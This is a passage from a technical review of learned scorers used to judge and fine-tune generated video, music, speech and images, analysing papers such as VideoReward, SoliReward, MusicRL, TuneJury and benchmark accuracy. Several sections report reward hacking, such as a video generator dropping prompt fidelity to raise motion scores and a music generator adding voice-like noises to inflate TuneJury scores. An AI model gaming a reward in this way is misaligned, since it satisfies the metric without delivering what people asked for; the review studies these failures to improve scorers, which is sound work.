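The Wasserstein distance measures how different the two sets of ratings are. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of ratings moved times the number of points they move. To turn A's ratings into B's, half must move down two points and half up two, so the distance is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. If clip B had received 2, 2, 4 and 4, the distance would be 1. The KL divergence of B from A is infinite in both cases because the two clips have no rating in common, so it doesn't show that the second pair is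 closer.

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Human Sense*, use this distance to train a scorer that predicts a distribution of ratings over several aspects. Their data come from Video-Bench, in which four people rated each of 8,799 clips. They treat a clip's ratings as reliable if three of the four match and the fourth is within a point of them. By this standard, 29 percent of the clips they examined had unreliable ratings for the action shown and 43 percent for motion. They trained a first scorer on only the clips with reliable ratings, then used it to relabel the others.

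This step removes the disagreement that a distribution could have represented. Clip A keeps its label of 3. Clip B gets whatever the first scorer predicts, say 3.4, and its target distribution puts all the weight on that number. For a predicted distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the squared distance (in the version that squares each movement) to a single point $y$ is

$$W_2^2 = (\mu - y)^2 + s^2$$

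Clip B's raters split evenly between 1 and 5. A prediction that matches them exactly has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so its squared distance from the label of 3.4 is $0.16 + 4 = 4.16$. A prediction of 3.4 with no spread has a squared distance of zero. Training therefore pushes the scorer toward predictions with less spread, even for clips on which raters disagreed.

Using the original ratings as the target would preserve the disagreement, but that isn't always desirable. If two people missed a fault, the low ratings are more accurate, and the right label may be near 1. If the raters disagree about taste, no single number can represent all of their views.

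Relabeling improved accuracy only slightly in Zhai and colleagues' test. On pairs with a clear winner, accuracy for motion rose from 86.4 to 87.9 percent. The test had about 100 pairs, and these percentages are consistent with 66 of them having a clear winner, so the gain is one pair. With ties included, the gain was six pairs.

### Pass or fail

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) try to prevent disagreement among annotators by having them judge single clips, which is easier than comparing clips. Annotators decide whether each clip passes or fails on deformed subjects, physical plausibility or prompt fidelity. Five annotators who tried both methods agreed 77 percent of the time on single clips and 55 percent on comparisons. Agreement was still higher for single clips after correcting for chance.

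Pass-or-fail labels are easier to give than comparisons but provide less information, because two clips that both pass are not ranked against each other. Liu and colleagues collected both comparisons and 1-to-5 ratings from the same annotators, and the scorer trained on comparisons was more accurate at every dataset size they tried. Zhai and colleagues found that training on individual ratings worked better when the data was noisy. Comparisons are probably the better choice when annotators can reliably see small differences, and pass-or-fail labels when they can't.

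Lian and colleagues labeled 250,000 clips for training, then turned the labels into comparisons by treating every passing clip as better than every failing one, even when the prompts differed. Comparing clips across prompts can fix the constant that same-prompt comparisons leave arbitrary in each prompt's scores, but it didn't improve accuracy. For physical plausibility and deformity, accuracy was 76.7 percent with cross-prompt pairs and 76.8 percent with same-prompt pairs. In practice, cross-prompt pairs are useful because they let the researchers include prompts with only one clip.

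SoliReward's main change is to also pair passing clips with each other and treat them as ties, using the same half-and-half target as PickScore, so that their scores move closer together. This is meant to make the scorer harder to exploit. A loss based only on wins and losses doesn't limit score differences among passing clips, so the scorer may give very high scores to a few that share an irrelevant feature, which a generator can then learn to reproduce. SoliReward doesn't pair failing clips this way because one may be far worse than another.

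Suppose a generator makes eight clips for a prompt. Four fail and score 0, three pass and score 4, and one passes but scores 9 because of an irrelevant feature. After GRPO standardizes the scores within the group, the clips that scored 4 get +0.45 each and the clip that scored 9 gets +2.10, so training mostly reinforces that clip. If all four passing clips scored 4, each would get +1. Keeping the passing scores close together protects less when all eight clips pass, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies any remaining differences.

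Treating passing clips as ties makes sense only if passing means they are equally good. Lian and colleagues propose this as a test for each aspect. Ties suit a check for extra limbs better than a judgment of beauty, where one acceptable clip can be much more attractive than another.

### Fine-tuning video generators on these scores

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a video generator with a form of DPO, using VideoReward to choose the better clip in each training pair. They also used VideoReward to compare the tuned generator with the original, so the win rates below measure how well the generator learned to raise its VideoReward score, not how much people liked its videos. The constraint that keeps the generator close to the original has constant strength in one version and weakens to almost nothing at high noise levels in the other.

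| Constraint | Visual quality | Motion quality | Prompt fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 91% | 81% | 68% |
| Fading at high noise | 88% | 91% | 28% |

The second version produces better-looking, smoother videos according to the scorer but loses most comparisons on prompt fidelity, which Liu and colleagues call reward hacking. The second version's quality score on the automatic benchmark VBench also fell, from 84.4 to 81.5. They found a similar trade-off when they used the scorer's gradient to steer an unmodified generator. With all the weight on visual and motion quality, the win rate for prompt fidelity was 27 percent. A generator can probably make motion look smoother by leaving out the difficult part of a request, such as a fox and a rabbit playing a piano duet.

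Human judges confirmed the improvement from the version with a constant constraint. But Liu and colleagues warn that too much training seriously damaged the videos, and that VideoReward can keep giving high scores after people see a marked drop in quality. They limited the damage by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole generator.

Lian and colleagues fine-tuned HunyuanVideo with different scorers and measured the results automatically. Human fidelity, from the benchmark VBench-2.0, measures whether people's bodies, clothes and identities look right throughout a clip. The last column is VideoReward's motion score.

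| Scorer used for tuning | Human fidelity | Motion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| VideoReward's motion score | 0.870 | 0.16 |
| SoliReward without ties | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| SoliReward with ties among passing and among failing clips | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| SoliReward with ties among passing clips only | 0.900 | 0.33 |

The three versions of SoliReward had nearly the same accuracy, between 77.6 and 78.3 percent, but one was much more useful for training. Training with that version raised VideoReward's motion score more than training on the motion score itself did.

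Adding ties between passing clips improved human fidelity mainly by raising the identity score from 0.786 to 0.860, while anatomy barely changed. Reduced movement could explain the identity gain, because a person who hardly moves is easier to keep recognizable. Lian and colleagues didn't measure the amount of movement, but the higher motion score is some evidence against this explanation, since VideoReward is supposed to penalize still clips.

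Zhai and colleagues argue that the KL penalty discourages motion in generated video, because small movements keep the fine-tuned generator close to the original. They replaced it with a penalty based on Wasserstein distance and fine-tuned Wan2.1, a generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Dynamic degree, a measure of how much the clips move, was 36.29 without a penalty, 36.50 with the KL penalty and 36.48 with the new one. The KL penalty therefore did not reduce motion in this experiment. The new penalty improved other measures, including subject consistency, which rose from 89.05 to 91.90.

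The other results compare generators tuned on the original ratings with generators tuned on the relabeled ones. Relabeling raised dynamic degree by 0.7 to 1.8 points across three generators. The results don't include the generators before tuning, so they don't show whether tuning itself increased or reduced motion.

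## Scoring generated music, speech and sound

Listeners have to play two pieces of music one after the other and compare the second with their memory of the first, whereas they can look back and forth between two pictures. Listening also takes time. Google's MusicRL project used 300,000 comparisons between 20-second clips, and playing every pair once takes about 3,300 hours. Shorter excerpts save time, but a five-second excerpt can't show whether a whole song is coherent.

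Audio researchers have traditionally asked for ratings instead of comparisons. Listeners rate one clip at a time, usually from 1 to 5, and the average is the clip's mean opinion score (MOS). However, some people rate more generously than others. Suppose listener $j$ gives clip $i$ a rating of $q_i + b_j$, where $q_i$ is the clip's quality and $b_j$ is the listener's generosity. A good clip with a strict listener can then get a lower rating than a worse clip with a generous one. If the same listener judges both clips, the generosity cancels:

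$$(q_A + b_j) - (q_B + b_j) = q_A - q_B$$

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TuneJury*, make this argument for comparisons and add that a listener's standards also drift between sessions.

Tastes in music differ widely, and asking people to compare clips doesn't remove those differences. A request for "upbeat workout music" could mean a guitar solo or a techno beat. In *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) judged 156 pairs that users had already judged and agreed with the users only 60 percent of the time. *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) reports that three crowdworkers reached a majority on 88 percent of pairs for musicality and 76 percent for sound quality. If a tie counts as a third answer, three people answering at random would reach a majority 78 percent of the time, so the 76 percent for sound quality is no evidence of agreement.

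### Scores that stand in for human judgment

CLAP is the audio counterpart of CLIP and scores how well a recording matches a text. It was trained on captioned sounds, not human preferences.

Developers have used CLAP to make preference data. *MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the sound generators Tango 2 and TangoFlux both relied only on scores for how well a clip matches its text. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the TangoFlux procedure. The generator makes several clips for a prompt, CLAP scores them, and a high-scoring clip and a low-scoring one become the winner and loser for direct preference optimization. The result has the same form as human preference data, but the winner is only the clip that CLAP scored as a closer match to the prompt.

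CLAP is a poor guide to what people like. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.19 between CLAP scores and people's ratings of generated music. CLAP is better at measuring how well a clip fits its prompt. In *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a version of CLAP trained on music agreed with annotators 70 percent of the time on which of two clips better fit the prompt.

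Ziv and colleagues combined CLAP with two other automatic scores. One came from Audiobox Aesthetics, a predictor of production quality trained on human ratings. The other came from HuBERT, a network that sorts each moment of a clip into one of 1,024 learned sound categories. This score rises with the network's confidence in its choices, which is meant to reward music with a coherent structure. In each training pair, the winner had to beat the loser on all three scores.

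Training on CLAP alone raised the CLAP score from 0.33 to 0.38 but made the tempo less steady. The tempo's standard deviation within a clip rose from 7.8 to 8.4 beats per minute, whereas it fell to 6.0 after training on all three scores. Silence and noise also received very high HuBERT scores, so Ziv and colleagues excluded clips above a maximum HuBERT score.

Listeners preferred the fine-tuned generator to the original. Its wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of 12 points. Against MusicGen, a generator from Meta, the difference was 2 points, well within the margin of error.

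### MusicRL

Cideron and colleagues collected their comparisons on a public website for MusicLM, Google's music generator. A user typed a prompt, got two clips, and could award a trophy to one of them. The site gave no instructions about what to reward, and the researchers kept only choices by users who had played both clips.

The scorer, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, reads the prompt and the clip and outputs one number. A version trained from random weights did no better than chance, so the researchers started from MusicLM's weights instead. The scorer then predicted 60 percent of held-out choices correctly, the same rate the researchers achieved when they predicted the choices themselves.

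The scorer predicted users' choices about as accurately without the prompt. Users chose the clip that fit the prompt better, as measured by a text–music network called MuLan, only 51.6 percent of the time. Cideron and colleagues conclude that prompt fidelity was not a main driver of users' choices. Another possible explanation is that the two clips often matched the prompt about equally well, since both came from the same generator and prompt.

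Sound quality explained little more of users' preferences. A separate quality predictor picked the user's choice 53.3 percent of the time. Shortening the clips to three to five seconds lowered the scorer's accuracy from 60 to 56 percent, so some of what users liked takes longer than that to hear.

Cideron and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of MusicLM. The first used MuLan and the quality predictor as rewards, the second used the scorer trained on users' choices, and the third used the first version's rewards and then the second's. Experienced listeners rated pairs of clips for 101 prompts, with three listeners per pair. The win rates below exclude ties.

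| Fine-tuned version | Win rate against MusicLM |
|---|---|
| MuLan and quality | 83% |
| User scorer | 74% |
| Both, one after the other | 87% |

The combined version also beat the other two, with win rates of 66 and 62 percent. A scorer that is right only 60 percent of the time can therefore still improve a generator, because random errors partly cancel over thousands of training examples. But the 300,000 user choices did not produce a better generator than the two simpler rewards. The test may have favored those rewards, since listeners were told to consider prompt fidelity and sound quality as well as overall appeal. The listeners were also not the website's users, as Cideron and colleagues acknowledge.

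### DRAGON

Bai and colleagues had far less data and used ratings. Sixty-three people gave 2,301 ratings, from 1 to 5, to 1,676 generated pieces. At least 1,051 pieces have only one rating, so one listener's generosity or taste can determine a piece's label.

Bai and colleagues' predictor uses CLAP only to turn audio into numbers. A small regression model then estimates a rating from those numbers, without using the prompt. To fine-tune a generator, they made two pieces for each prompt and trained the generator to produce pieces more like the one with the higher predicted rating.

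They also tried a reward that needs no ratings. It splits a generated piece into short chunks and uses the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), the audio counterpart of FID, to measure how far their statistics are from those of a collection of real music. Twenty-one listeners then compared five-second excerpts from each fine-tuned generator with excerpts from the original generator.

| Reward | Win rate according to the predictor | Win rate according to listeners |
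|---|---|---|
| Predicted rating | 85.2% | 60.2% |
| Closeness to real music | 78.3% | 61.0% |

Both generators improved, but much less than the predictor's scores indicated. Bai and colleagues suggest that the first did slightly worse with listeners because it had overfitted to the predictor, but the difference of about three votes out of 420 is too small to support that explanation. The 2,301 ratings gave no detectable advantage over a reward that used none.

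### TuneJury

Kim and colleagues trained TuneJury on 17,554 pairs from four public collections. Three of these (AIME, MusicPrefs and Music Arena) contain direct comparisons. The fourth, SongEval, contains ratings by professional musicians, so the researchers paired songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point.

TuneJury gets its input from two existing networks, CLAP and MERT, the latter trained on music. Only a small network on top of them, with 2.8 million weights, learns from the comparisons. TuneJury can score a clip with or without a prompt, but the prompt has little effect on the score.

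TuneJury picked the preferred clip in 70.9 percent of held-out pairs. Its accuracy was 90.8 percent on the SongEval pairs, which are easy because the two clips' ratings must differ by a minimum amount, and about 68 percent on the direct comparisons. The gap between TuneJury's scores for the two clips is a useful sign of confidence. Accuracy was 46 percent, no better than guessing, for the tenth of pairs with the smallest score gaps and 97 percent for the tenth with the largest.

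TuneJury does worse on newer generators. It agreed with only about 54 percent of Music Arena votes from February and March 2026, after its training data ended. Kim and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant, estimated from about 100 new comparisons, to the scores of each new generator. This raised agreement by about 5 points. The constant helps rank different generators, but it can't help choose between two clips from the same one, because it changes both scores equally.

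#### Steering a generator

For a competition in instrumental music generation, Kim and colleagues scored about 535,000 training clips with TuneJury and gave the generator each clip's score alongside its description, so it learned which sounds go with high scores. When generating music, they asked for a score of 5, although no training clip scored above 2.76. They also had the generator make about 630 clips, selected the best tenth using TuneJury and CLAP, and trained it further on data that included them. This step raised the average TuneJury score from 0.03 to 0.52 and brought the music closer to real recordings, as measured by FAD.

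One version of the generator exploited TuneJury's scores by adding voice-like noises to instrumental music. The researchers had trained it on audio with the vocals removed, but the scores came from the original recordings and partly reflected whether someone was singing. The noises probably arose because removing vocals leaves faint traces of them, which were more common in clips with high scores. This version's FAD was 0.515, compared with 0.337 for one trained with scores for the instrumental audio. Even the final generator sometimes made such noises, so the researchers ran every clip through vocal-removal software three times.

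Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they adjusted a generator's starting noise to raise its TuneJury score. For the generator SAO-small, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.40, but the music moved further from real recordings and matched the prompts slightly less well. TangoFlux started from a much lower score of −0.98 and improved on all three measures. Kim and colleagues argue that such trade-offs are evidence that TuneJury has learned something real about preferences, because random noise would not produce them so consistently. But a scorer that had learned an irrelevant feature could produce them too, so listeners would still need to confirm that the music improved.

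### How accurate current music scorers are

CMI-RewardBench tests scorers on 1,340 Music Arena votes and 500 pairs from CMI-Pref, a new collection of 4,027 comparisons by 31 annotators. Its prompts can include lyrics and a reference recording as well as a description. The table shows how often each scorer correctly predicted which clip people found more musical. Kim and colleagues measured TuneJury's accuracy themselves on the same test pairs.

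| Scorer | Music Arena | CMI-Pref |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobox Aesthetics, production quality | 67.5% | 73.8% |
| SongEval's scorer | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| TuneJury | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| CMI-RM | 73.4% | 78.2% |

CMI-RM, Ma and colleagues' own scorer, has an advantage on CMI-Pref because it was trained on other pairs from that collection. When three annotators judged the CMI-Pref test pairs again, they agreed with the original labels 75.2 percent of the time, so the best scorers are already about as accurate as another listener. SongEval's scorer was trained only on ratings and still does as well as the scorers trained on comparisons. These results therefore give little support to the argument that comparisons suit music better than ratings, perhaps because professional musicians use a rating scale more consistently than other people.

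CMI-RM was trained first on 110,000 pairs labeled by the language model Qwen3-Omni, then on 6,647 examples labeled by people. Its accuracy on Music Arena was 64.3 percent when trained only on the AI labels and 71.3 percent when trained only on the much smaller set of human labels. On a set of 500 rated clips, the AI labels were more useful, with an average correlation with human ratings of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for human labels alone and 0.55 for both.

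### Speech

Generated speech has to contain the right words and sound natural, and these are usually measured separately. The word error rate compares an automatic transcript of the speech with the intended text. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the intended text, so two errors in a 20-word sentence give 10 percent. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* that this rate can improve while the speech becomes less natural. A flat, robotic voice, for example, may be very easy to transcribe.

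MOS predictors are meant to measure how speech sounds. They learn from recordings that people have rated and estimate the average rating of a new one. NISQA, a widely used predictor, does this without a reference recording, so it can score generated speech for which no human recording exists. Developers can use the predicted rating as a reward, either to fine-tune the generator or to choose the best of several versions of a sentence. Cideron and colleagues note that earlier work on generated audio used the second method.

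In one experiment, MusicRL fine-tuned a music generator with a predictor of mean opinion score (MOS) as the only reward. The predictor was trained on clips each rated for sound quality by three people. Fine-tuning raised the predicted MOS from 3.5 to 4.6 out of 5, but after 10,000 steps, a second model, trained on users' choices, began to give the music lower scores. Cideron and colleagues interpret this as over-optimization, though the evidence is a disagreement between the two models rather than a listening test. Fine-tuning a speech generator on a MOS predictor could cause the same problem.

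Researchers have also begun to train speech scorers on comparisons. Kim and colleagues cite SpeechJudge, published in 2026, which judges how natural speech sounds.

### Sound with picture

Some generators now produce video and sound together. A scorer that receives only one of them can't check whether they match, for example whether the sound of a door slamming comes at the moment the door shuts. *VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a judge that receives the prompt, picture and sound together. The judge writes a comparison of two clips, rates each from 1 to 10 on five qualities, and then picks a winner.

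The training data contained two kinds of pairs. In 4,390 easy pairs, the clips came from different generators, one clearly better than the other. In 9,146 hard pairs, the same generator made both clips from the same prompt with different starting noise. A judge trained only on easy pairs could learn to recognize the better generator by some superficial feature, such as its typical color or background hiss, instead of learning to judge quality. The clips in a hard pair share such features, so they are less useful for telling the clips apart. Fine-tuning also requires comparing clips from one generator, the one being trained. The judge's training started with the easy pairs because hard pairs alone might make it difficult to learn the format and the basics of comparison.

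Hard pairs also need human labels. In trials with 200 pairs of each kind, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80 percent of easy pairs but only 60 percent of hard ones. Huang and colleagues therefore had Gemini choose the winners of the easy pairs and write the evaluations. For the hard pairs, people chose the winners and named the qualities that decided their choice. Gemini wrote evaluations of these pairs too, but the researchers kept only the 4,436 that matched the person's choice and rated the winner higher on every quality the person had named.

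The last stage used GRPO, with a reward that depends on both the winner and the reasons:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{correct winner} + \text{share of named qualities rated in the right order})$$

Suppose a person preferred a clip for its sound quality and its timing. A judge that picks the same clip but rates only its sound quality higher scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}) = 0.75$. A judge that guesses the right clip for the wrong reasons therefore scores lower than one that also gets the reasons right.

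| Test pairs | VA-Judger | Qwen3-Omni before training | Seven automatic metrics combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76.3% | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Hard | 66.0% | 54.8% | 58.0% |
| From other generators | 63.4% | 55.0% | 52.4% |

The training helped, but these figures don't separate the effect of the hard pairs from that of the other training. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator LTX-2 with VA-Judger as the reward. Twenty people chose among three versions of a clip for each of 200 prompts. They picked the clip from the model tuned with VA-Judger 62.3 percent of the time, the one from a model tuned on separate automatic metrics 27.6 percent, and the one from the original model 10.1 percent.

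The generator trained with VA-Judger did worst on DeSync, an automatic measure of the time offset between picture and sound. Its offset was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the original generator and 0.23 for the version trained on separate metrics. Huang and colleagues point out that this last version was trained directly on DeSync, which explains its low offset but not why training with VA-Judger increased the offset. Either VA-Judger gives too little weight to timing, or DeSync is a poor measure of what people notice.

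### How much human data there is

There is far less human evidence for audio than for images. Broukhim and colleagues screened about 500 papers in March 2025 and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio.

| Collection | Judges | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MusicRL | Website users | 300,000 comparisons |
| AIME | Crowdworkers | 15,600 comparisons |
| VAPref-10K, video with sound | Annotators | About 10,300 comparisons |
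| CMI-Pref | 31 annotators | 4,027 comparisons |
| Music Arena | Website visitors | 2,800 comparisons |
| MusicPrefs | Crowdworkers | 2,520 comparisons |
| SongEval | Professional musicians | Ratings of 2,399 songs |
| DRAGON | 63 raters | 2,301 ratings of 1,676 pieces |

MusicRL's collection is the only music preference dataset comparable in size to the large image datasets, but it is private, according to *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (2025). AIME, CMI-Pref, Music Arena and MusicPrefs together contain about 25,000 comparisons. Pick-a-Pic has more than 20 times as many, and the Arena image scorer was trained on about 200 times as many.

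With so little data, one collection can dominate a scorer's training. AIME supplies 12,480 of TuneJury's 17,554 training pairs, so TuneJury learned mostly from the choices of one group of crowdworkers listening to music from 12 sources.

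## Testing a scorer against human judgement

The meaning of a preference accuracy figure depends on how much the judges disagreed, how the test treats ties, and which images it contains. On some collections of images, two people agree only about 65 percent of the time, so a scorer with 65 percent accuracy on them isn't necessarily poor.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs of images from 40 prompts. Two annotators chose the same image 65.3 percent of the time, and two of the researchers agreed 71.2 percent of the time. ImageReward's accuracy on its own test set is 65.1 percent, so it predicts an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would.

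A scorer that has learned the average preference can do better. If a share $p$ of people prefer the more popular image in a pair, two random people agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, while an ideal scorer matches a random person with probability $p$. Let $a$ be the average agreement over all pairs and $c$ the ideal scorer's accuracy. Then

$$a \;\le\; c \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)}$$

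The ceiling $c$ is lowest when people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others, and highest when every pair divides people in the same proportion. With $a = 0.653$, the ceiling lies between 65.3 and 77.7 percent. ImageReward could be at the ceiling or more than 12 points below it, and the agreement figure alone is not enough to tell which. The test comparisons also come from annotators who agreed with the researchers more than most did, so the ceiling on the test set may be somewhat higher.

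On HPD v2, two people agree 78.1 percent of the time, so the best possible accuracy at predicting one person's choices is between 78.1 and 87.5 percent. Wu and colleagues also found that individuals agree with the annotators' averaged ranking 85.0 percent of the time. Their scorer, HPS v2, gets 83.3 percent, which is between the two human agreement rates.

Removing disputed pairs from a benchmark raises the highest accuracy a scorer can reach, and scorers' measured accuracy rises too. Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRM*, found mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, so they had three experts relabel its pairs and kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. With no change to either scorer, PickScore's accuracy rose from 70.0 to 79.2 percent and HPSv3's from 70.9 to 81.0 percent.

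### PickScore's "superhuman" accuracy

Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore superhuman because it predicted users' preferences on Pick-a-Pic's test set with 70.5 percent accuracy, compared with 68.0 percent for their human experts. Those experts were friends and coworkers who had to guess what strangers wanted, so the result doesn't show that PickScore judges images better than the users themselves.

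The half-point rule for ties makes both figures look further from chance than they are. Picking winners at random earns 50 percent on average. Always answering "tie" earns half a point on every pair with a winner and a full point on every tie, so it does better:

$$0.5\,(1 - t) + t = 0.5 + \frac{t}{2}$$

where $t$ is the share of ties. Kirstain and colleagues report 56.8 percent for random choice, which is exactly what this strategy would earn if 68 of the 500 test pairs were ties. The LAION aesthetic predictor also gets 56.8 percent, as it would if its best setting were to call everything a tie. PickScore's lead over this baseline is 13.7 points, and the experts' lead is 11.2.

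### The same scorers on four tests

Ma and colleagues compared the main scorers on the test sets of four collections. The scorer MPS was trained on a separate collection of 918,000 comparisons.

| Scorer | HPD v3 | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 59.9% | 76.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
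| HPS v1 | 63.8% | 77.6% | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPS v2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| MPS | 64.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 72.8% | 66.8% |

Every scorer scores highest on HPD v2, where many pairs compare a good generator's output with a weak one's. HPSv3 scores 76.9 percent on HPD v3 but 66.8 percent on ImageReward's test, partly because ImageReward's labels are noisier. Comparing scorers within a column avoids these differences between test sets.

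Most scorers rank highest on data similar to what they were trained on. HPSv3 leads the next-best scorer by 11.3 points on its own dataset, HPD v3, but by only about 2 points on Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2, and it trails MPS on ImageReward's test. PickScore and HPS v2 use the same starting network and loss, yet HPS v2 scores 3.5 points higher than PickScore on its own dataset, HPD v2, and 6.7 points lower on PickScore's dataset, Pick-a-Pic. ImageReward is an exception, since HPS v2 does at least as well as ImageReward on ImageReward's own test.

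The aesthetic predictor beats ImageReward on HPD v2 even though it doesn't take the prompt as input. A high score on that test is therefore weak evidence that a scorer can measure whether an image matches its prompt.

Small differences in the table mean little. Wu and colleagues measured 62.9 percent for PickScore on ImageReward's test, while Ma and colleagues report 61.6 percent for the same scorer and test. In the Pick-a-Pic column, five figures come from Kirstain and colleagues, who give credit for ties. The other three are comparable with these only if their scoring follows the same rule.

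### Ranking whole generators

A scorer that often picks the wrong image can still rank generators correctly, because random errors largely cancel in the averages. Suppose individual scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and generator A's images score 0.2 higher on average than B's. A's image then scores higher in only 56 percent of single comparisons. With 1,000 images from each generator, the sampling error of the difference in averages is about 0.045, so the scorer will almost always rank A first, unless it has a consistent bias, such as one toward attractive faces.

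Xu and colleagues ranked six image generators, and ImageReward put them in the same order, for a rank correlation of 1.00. The human ranking used the best of each generator's ten images for each prompt, while ImageReward's scores were averaged over 1,000 images per generator. The top two generators' scores differed by only 0.016. When ImageReward scored images made for COCO captions instead of users' prompts, DALL-E 2 moved from third to first, and the correlation with the original human ranking fell to 0.77.

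On the same nine generator settings, PickScore's correlation with human preference was 0.917 and FID's was −0.900. Kirstain and colleagues then ran a larger test with 14,000 user choices covering 45 settings of four generators. They used these choices to compute Elo ratings for the settings. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a win raises a player's rating more if the opponent was rated higher. They then repeated the calculation using each scorer's predictions instead of the users' choices, and compared the resulting ratings with those from the users' choices.

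| Scorer | Six generators (Xu) | 45 settings (Kirstain) | HPD v3 benchmark (Ma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| ImageReward | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| PickScore | – | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| HPS v2 | – | – | 0.87 |
| HPSv3 | – | – | 0.94 |

ImageReward's correlation ranges from 0.49 to 1.00, and in each study the researchers' own scorer has the highest correlation. The 45 settings are probably the hardest to rank because many of them use the same generator at different guidance scales.

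### Choosing the best of many

When a scorer is used to select one image from a large set, its highest scores need to be accurate. On prompts with eight images each, ImageReward's first choice was people's favorite 39.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.2 percent for CLIP. People also compared the images that different scorers had selected from sets of up to 64. ImageReward's choices won 69.3 percent of the time against CLIP's and 77.1 percent against random ones. In their introduction, Xu and colleagues give ImageReward's advantage over CLIP as 38.6 percent, which matches the 19.3 points by which its win rate exceeds 50 percent, divided by 50.

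Kirstain and colleagues' test used 100 images for each of 100 prompts.

| PickScore's choice compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|
| CLIP-H's choice | 71.3% |
| A random image from the 100 | 82.0% |
| The aesthetic predictor's choice | 85.1% |

Images chosen by the aesthetic predictor did no better against PickScore's choices than random images did. The same predictor is 76.8 percent accurate on HPD v2, so a scorer can be accurate on one set of pairs and still select no better than chance from another set of images.

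Accuracy also falls quickly as the number of candidates grows. Kan and colleagues trained a judge for edited images that was right on 81.2 percent of pairs, 42.0 percent of groups of three and 19.6 percent of groups of four. The accuracy expected from guessing also falls, to about 4 percent if the judge has to put all four images in the right order.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

Older test sets contain few images from current generators. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks: generating images, editing images, producing sequences of text and images, and reasoning about images. The outputs come from 23 models and agents, including GPT-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

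For the first three tasks, nine vision-language models judged every pair in both orders. The researchers discarded a pair if at least 90 percent of the verdicts agreed, then had three professional annotators judge each remaining pair. They also dropped close and disputed pairs, which left about half, and annotators agreed on these 95.6 percent of the time. Each reasoning pair instead contains a correct, soundly argued answer and one whose result or reasoning is wrong.

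Because people agree so often on these pairs, a score of 60 percent here is much worse than 65 percent on ImageReward's test. But the first filter ran before anyone had labeled the pairs, so it also removed those on which nearly all of the nine models made the same mistake, and the benchmark can't reveal errors that those models shared.

| Scorer or judge | Image generation | Image editing | Measured by |
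|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 54.0% | – | Hu and colleagues |
| HPS v2 | 54.7% | – | Hu and colleagues |
| PickScore | 58.6% | – | Hu and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% | – | Hu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% | 73.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | Hu and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 68.5% | Kan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.9% | Kan and colleagues |
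| RubricRM, 9 billion parameters | 72.0% | 75.4% | Kan and colleagues |
| MJ1 | 80.2% | 78.1% | Kumar and colleagues |

The scorers trained on human choices do worst. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because several of them learned from images made by much older generators. Kan and colleagues' results support this explanation. On GenAI-Bench, which dates from 2024, PickScore scored 70.0 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 64.2 percent. On the newer benchmark, PickScore scored 57.6 percent and GPT-5.4 scored 67.5 percent.

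Training on human choices still helps if the starting model and the data are recent enough. RubricRM writes a weighted list of criteria for each prompt before it scores the images. In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) built a judge of the same name from Qwen3-VL. MJ1 describes both images and checks its claims against those descriptions before it gives a verdict. Its training also rewards it for still choosing the same image when the two swap places. Before the researchers added this reward, the judge chose the first candidate about twice as often as the second. On image generation, the starting model scored 60.0 percent and MJ1 scored 80.2. Averaged over all four tasks, MJ1 scored 77.0 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 76.3.

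Gaps of one or two points between rows measured by different teams aren't reliable. The sampling error with 1,000 pairs is about 1.5 points, and the teams used different instructions. For example, the same model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, scored 59.4 percent in one study and 61.2 percent in the other.

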